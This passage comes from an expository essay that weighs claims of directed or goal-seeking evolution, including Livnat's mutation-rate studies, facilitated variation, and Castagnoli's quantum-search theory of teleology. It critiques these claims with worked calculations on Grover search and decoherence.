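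The most frequent mutation in the same data is also poor evidence for directed mutation. It deletes three DNA letters and appeared in *HBB* at about 89 times the expected rate. It produces an unstable haemoglobin, Hb-Leiden, which can cause anaemia.

Melamed, Shemer and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with the gene *APOL1* in *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations*. One mutation in this gene protects against African sleeping sickness, though two copies greatly increase the risk of kidney disease. It was the most frequent mutation they could observe in that region of the gene, and this time it was significantly more frequent in Africans than in Europeans.

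Brian Charlesworth rejected the sickle-cell result as evidence against neo-Darwinism in a guest post on Why Evolution Is True. Commenters in a Peaceful Science forum thread on the *APOL1* paper suspected cherry-picking. Mutation rates vary so much that some useful mutations are bound to have high rates. Evidence that mutations are directed would have to show that useful mutations have high rates more often than harmful ones do. Two sites are too few to show this, particularly as Livnat's group chose both because they have a famous useful mutation. Mutation rates can also differ between populations for other reasons. *The impact of ancestral, genetic, and environmental influences on germline de novo*, a study of about 10,000 families, found modest differences in mutation rate between people of different ancestry, which could be due to genes or environment.

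If the difference is real, past selection might not explain it easily. Suppose a genetic variant raised the rate of the sickle-cell mutation to 5 in 100 million, and a child with the mutation was 10 per cent more likely to survive. The variant would improve its carriers' prospects by about 5 parts in a billion in each generation, about 20,000 times too little for selection to act on in a population of 10,000. The variant could also spread by lying next to a useful mutation it had produced, but such mutations would still be very rare.

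Livnat therefore proposes another mechanism in *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement*, in which selection and recombination gradually build up interactions between genes, and these interactions make particular mutations more likely at the relevant places. For example, cells sometimes edit a letter in the RNA copy of a gene, and the same process might eventually cause a matching change in the DNA. Nobody has shown that this happened at the sickle-cell site. If it did, the mutation would arise often because of what had been useful to earlier generations, not because of a future goal.

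### Bodies that vary in useful ways

Kirschner and Gerhart, the biologists in Nagel's footnote, explain how undirected mutations could often be useful. Their theory of facilitated variation starts from the fact that animals' bodies develop through flexible processes. When a limb bone grows longer, the limb does not need separate mutations for longer muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Muscle cells move into the growing limb, nerves grow extra branches and keep those that connect, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen.

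If development can make two of three necessary adjustments by itself, the wait in the earlier population of small sea animals falls from about 50 million years to about 4,100 years.

Selection can favour flexible development because it helps embryos survive, regardless of any effect on future evolution. Every embryo has to cope with injuries, changes in temperature and small errors in growth, and it is more likely to survive if its blood vessels can adjust their paths as they grow. The same flexibility helps when a mutation disturbs development, and explaining this benefit does not require a law that directs evolution towards future outcomes.

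### Looking for a bias towards a distant outcome

All these experiments look for mutations that help an organism in conditions it faces now or that its ancestors faced, not for steps towards a distant outcome. A law that favoured conscious life needn't make *E. coli* better at surviving a virus, so Luria and Delbrück's result doesn't count against it. Replica plating can't rule it out either, since a mutation that arose because of its distant consequences would also be present before exposure to the selecting agent.

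To test for such a law, researchers would need a list of mutations that lay on the path to conscious animals. They might get one by reconstructing the ancient genes behind the first nerve cells, as biologists have done for some other proteins. They could then put those genes into living cells and measure how often the historical mutations recur without selection. They would need to compare each one with mutations of the same chemical type, next to the same DNA letters, that were not on the path. They would also have to fix the list before counting, so that they couldn't choose mutations for being frequent. Even then, the test could miss a law that acts only in lineages that still have a chance of becoming conscious, which might not include yeast cells in a laboratory.

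A small bias could easily escape such a test. Suppose that one mutation in 1,000 lies on the path and a law makes these mutations 10 per cent more frequent. Among M mutations, about M/1,000 would be on the path by chance, give or take √(M/1,000), and the law would add M/10,000. For the addition to be three times as large as the random variation,

M/10,000 = 3√(M/1,000), so M = 900,000.

Radrizzani and Hurst's *E. coli* data would contain three or four mutations on the path whether or not the law holds. The study of 10,000 families comes closer, with roughly 600,000 mutations if each child has about 60 new ones.

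On the earlier 50-step path, raising the odds of a forward move by 10 per cent, from 1:1 to 1.1:1, would cut the number of moves needed from 2,500 to about 830. But a bias this small would barely help if useful mutations were a million times too rare.

A bias strong enough to fill a gap that large would be much easier to detect. If a law made a one-in-a-hundred-million change 10,000 times as frequent, about two of the 10,000 children in the family study would have it. Geneticists know of mutations that recur far more often than expected, but the one that first drew attention to them causes Apert syndrome, a disorder of the skull and hands. Seplyarskiy, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia* that sperm-forming cells with such a mutation multiply faster than their neighbours, so the mutation becomes common in sperm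 even though it harms the child.

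## A proposal that quantum physics makes evolution faster and goal-directed

Nagel never says how much faster a teleological law would make evolution, but the physicist Giuseppe Castagnoli does in *The physical basis of teleological evolutions* (2025). Castagnoli names Nagel as one of the few thinkers who still defend teleology, and argues that a search by a quantum computer is already an example of it. If life evolved in a similar way, it could have needed only about the square root of the usual number of steps, such as a million instead of a trillion.

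### A ball in a chest of drawers

If Bob hides a ball in one of N drawers and Alice opens them one at a time, she needs about N/2 openings on average, and N − 1 at worst, to locate it. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a method that lets a quantum computer locate it in about √N steps.

A quantum computer can hold all the drawer numbers at once in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities. Each possibility has an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of finding that possibility when someone measures the computer. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other, which physicists call interference.

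With four drawers, each amplitude starts at 1/2, so each drawer has a one in four chance. In Grover's method, opening a drawer means running a test on the whole superposition, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for the drawer with the ball. The computer then replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all four.

| | Amplitude of the right drawer | Amplitude of each other drawer |
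|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the test | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the replacement, with m = 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now finds the ball with certainty after one step, where ordinary searching could take three openings. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, worked out the chance of success after j steps for any number of drawers:

sin²((2j + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N.

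For large N it comes close to 1 after about (π/4)√N steps. With 1,048,576 drawers, that is 804 steps.

### Half the answer in advance

Castagnoli explains the saving by what he calls the advanced knowledge rule, under which Alice needs only as many steps as someone who already knew half the information about the solution. Suppose the four drawers are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the ball is in 01. If Alice knows that the second digit is 1, the ball must be in 01 or 11. She opens one of them, and if it is empty, the ball is in the other. With N drawers, knowing half the digits leaves √N drawers to search.

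Castagnoli argues that Alice must really have this knowledge because she always succeeds, and that she can only have got it from the answer she will read at the end. In his account, the measurement that sets the problem fixes half of the ball's number, and Alice's final measurement fixes the other half, which travels back in time to the start. The number can be divided in several ways, and he takes all the resulting time loops to exist in superposition. Castagnoli (2026), in *Quantum mechanics provides the physical basis of teleological evolutions*, therefore describes a quantum search as an evolution attracted "by its own end product".

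For large N, the rule gives only the right order of magnitude. With 1,048,576 drawers, the rule leaves 1,024 to search, which could take 1,023 openings, whereas Grover's method takes 804 steps.

Castagnoli also says that mainstream theory has no single quantitative explanation of quantum speedups. It does at least have a single way to calculate them, which doesn't involve anything travelling back in time. *Span programs and quantum query complexity* (2009) proves that a quantity called the general adversary bound gives, to within a logarithmic factor, the number of queries a quantum computer needs to compute any yes-or-no function of bits. Li and Shirley explain this and related results by the computer scientist Ben Reichardt in *The General Adversary Bound* (2021).

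### Whether the answer has to come from the future

The four-drawer calculation also runs forwards, since each amplitude depends only on earlier ones. An ordinary opening checks only one drawer, but Grover's test acts on all four possibilities at once, so Alice doesn't need to know beforehand which two to consider.

Castagnoli calls his account an interpretation and accepts that it leaves the mathematics of the computation unchanged. No experiment on a quantum computer could therefore distinguish it from the standard account. He finds backward causation even in a simple superposition, which he compares to a legendary monk whose disciples saw him on both banks of a river at once. The monk could have done this by reaching one bank, going back in time and then walking to the other. But a wave can pass on both sides of a rock without going back in time, and amplitudes spread much as waves do.

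A quantum search passes through the answer and keeps going, unlike a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, so it is also misleading to say that the answer attracts the search. Alice has to know when to stop. With four drawers, a second step reduces her chance of success from certainty to one in four, no better than a guess. With 1,048,576 drawers, success is almost certain after 804 steps, but after 1,608 the chance is only about 1 in 11 billion.

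### From drawers to living things

To apply this to life, Castagnoli assumes that the whole universe evolves as one quantum system. It starts as a superposition of universes with the same laws but different values for the constants of physics. None contains life at first, and later only those with suitable constants contain sentient creatures. The constants therefore become correlated with life, just as Bob's choice of drawer becomes correlated with Alice's answer. He concludes that life could have developed in about the square root of the usual number of steps (a quadratic speedup), and that evolution on Earth would share this speedup.

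His example is feathers, which dinosaurs had for many millions of years before any of them flew. He accepts that feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, but suggests that mutations leading to flight were already more likely than they would be by chance. He also thinks a speedup could help explain the Cambrian explosion, though animals with nervous systems had already existed for tens of millions of years by then.

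Castagnoli claims only that there is "room" for a speedup, since knowing half the answer saves nothing unless the process uses it. He calls the assumption about the universe hypothetical, and in *Quantum computational speedup and retrocausality* (2025) he calls the extension to life speculation. He also notes that present quantum computations involve about a thousand quantum bits and last a few dozen microseconds.

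Even with these qualifications, a correlation doesn't show that a search took place. Castagnoli says he never needs to examine the process, because it is enough that two unrelated quantities end up matched. But a computer can match Alice's number to Bob's by copying it, and an ordinary computer can do that as quickly as a quantum one. Similarly, a universe with suitable constants could produce life without anything having searched through the other universes. In Castagnoli's model, the constants of each universe never change.

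To argue that a possible speedup actually happened, he supposes that the universe searched at random, and cites a result that even a random quantum search is fast. *A Quantum Random Walk Search Algorithm* (Shenvi, Kempe and Whaley, 2002) describes that search, which is highly directed. It starts in an equal superposition of every possibility, a special rule marks the target, and the operator stops it after a calculated number of steps, when its chance of success is about half. If someone measured its "coin" after every step, it would become an ordinary random walk.

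Castagnoli's interpretation leaves the mathematics of quantum theory unchanged, so it also leaves the probability of every mutation unchanged. It therefore gives no reason to expect more mutations towards flight than standard quantum theory predicts. Nagel's law, by contrast, would make some mutations more likely than physics alone does.

Biologists could still test his prediction that mutations are more likely if they will later survive selection. They could grow many bacterial cultures without a virus, freeze a sample of each, and only then toss a coin to decide which cultures to expose to the virus. If later selection made resistance mutations more likely, the frozen samples from the exposed cultures would contain more of them than the other samples.

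### Keeping a superposition intact

Interference between possibilities stops once something in the surroundings, even the motion of a passing molecule, carries a record of which one occurred. Physicists call this decoherence. The possibilities then behave like ordinary alternatives. In the four-drawer search, each drawer would have a one in four chance whatever the sign of its amplitude, so Alice could only guess, even after the test.

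Living things are warm and wet, so their molecules collide constantly, and these collisions destroy quantum superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that superpositions in nerve cells last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the processes that matter for thought take at least a thousandth of a second. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) concludes that decoherence makes large-scale quantum computation in warm, wet systems very implausible. Quantum effects do occur in organisms, for example in photosynthesis, but a quantum search for better animals would require whole populations to stay in superposition for generations.

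Castagnoli replies that the universe can stay coherent as a whole because it has no surroundings. He accepts that life on Earth doesn't stay coherent, but argues that it still gets the speedup because it takes the same time as its counterpart within the universe's evolution and can't use more resources than the whole universe. This doesn't follow. The pump that cools a quantum computer may run for exactly as long as the computation and use only part of the power, but it isn't carrying out a quantum search.

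### A quantum model of adaptive mutation

In 1999, the microbiologist Johnjoe McFadden and the physicist Jim Al-Khalili made a more modest proposal to explain why starving bacteria seemed to acquire the mutations they needed.

McFadden and Al-Khalili's model starts with a single proton in the DNA. The proton can move to a neighbouring position by tunnelling, a quantum effect in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross. If the proton has moved when the cell copies its DNA, the copy can contain a wrong letter. They suggested that a starving cell might remain in a superposition of mutated and unmutated states. If lactose is present and the mutation lets the cell digest it, the cell grows, which ends the superposition and makes the mutation permanent. Cells that turn out unmutated can return to a superposition and get another chance to mutate.

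McFadden and Al-Khalili, in *Comment on Book Review of 'Quantum Evolution'*, compare this to a million particles in a box with two wells, with about ten in the shallower well at any time. Looking into the box doesn't change the numbers. But if someone keeps scooping out the particles in the shallower well, others tunnel in to replace them, and eventually all the particles in the box can be removed. The model needs no influence from the future, because the lactose is already there.

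In *A review of Johnjoe McFadden's book "Quantum Evolution"*, Donald (2001) objects that no cell could keep such a superposition for the 1 to 100 seconds the model requires. The two states differ by much more than one proton. The normal protein contains an amino acid with one more nitrogen atom and five more hydrogen atoms than its replacement in the mutant, and this difference would quickly affect the surrounding molecules. In their reply, McFadden and Al-Khalili concede that they had estimated decoherence for only one proton and that this part of their argument was weak, but say that nobody has a method for calculating it for the whole system.

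A different objection applies even if the superposition lasts. Ogryzko (2008), in *On two quantum approaches to adaptive mutations in bacteria*, points out that the model uses superposition but not interference, which Grover's search needs. Once the cell has made a mutant copy of its DNA, it can use that copy to grow whether or not the superposition survives. Quantum physics may cause the original error, but it doesn't help the cell find a useful one. The same is true of the box, since removing the product of an ordinary reversible chemical reaction also causes more of it to form.

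Ogryzko prefers his own model, in which the whole cell is in superposition, but Donald found an earlier version of it equally implausible. In *Proton Tunnelling in DNA Mutation*, McFadden describes the 1999 paper as entirely theoretical and says he is looking for experimental evidence of proton tunnelling in DNA. The more recent *DNA as a quantum system in evolution* suggests that, where coherence dominates, quantum walks could explore genetic sequences faster than ordinary random changes, but calls this hypothesis speculative.

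### How much a square root would save

Even if evolution could run a quantum search, with nothing to guide it towards the target it could at best cut the number of tries to about the square root. Dohotaru and Høyer (2008), in *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem*, prove that no quantum method can search an unordered set faster than Grover's. In Wilf and Ewens's example, guessing every letter afresh each round takes about 10³²⁰⁴¹ rounds. A quantum search would still need about 10¹⁶⁰²⁰, which is far too many.

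The saving looks more useful for smaller searches. Boyer and colleagues show that when t of N possibilities would work, a quantum search takes about √(N/t) steps. If 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences works as a certain enzyme, as Axe estimates, the search takes about 10³⁸ steps, fewer than the 10⁴⁰ proteins that Eden guessed life had tried. But the steps of a quantum search must happen one after another, so cells can't simply divide them up. If 10³⁰ bacteria each searched a separate batch of 10⁴⁷ sequences, each would still need about 10²³ steps. At one step per generation, that is about a billion times more generations than any bacterial line has had.

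How much the proposal shortens waiting times depends on what counts as a step, which Castagnoli doesn't specify for living things. Durrett and Schmidt calculated a wait of 162 million years for a particular pair of mutations in humans. If a step is a generation, taking the square root of the number of steps reduces the wait to about 2,500 generations, or 64,000 years. If a step is a year, the wait falls to about 13,000 years.

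In Wilf and Ewens's other game, where selection keeps each correct letter, knowing half the letters in advance would save only about 27 of the 414 rounds.
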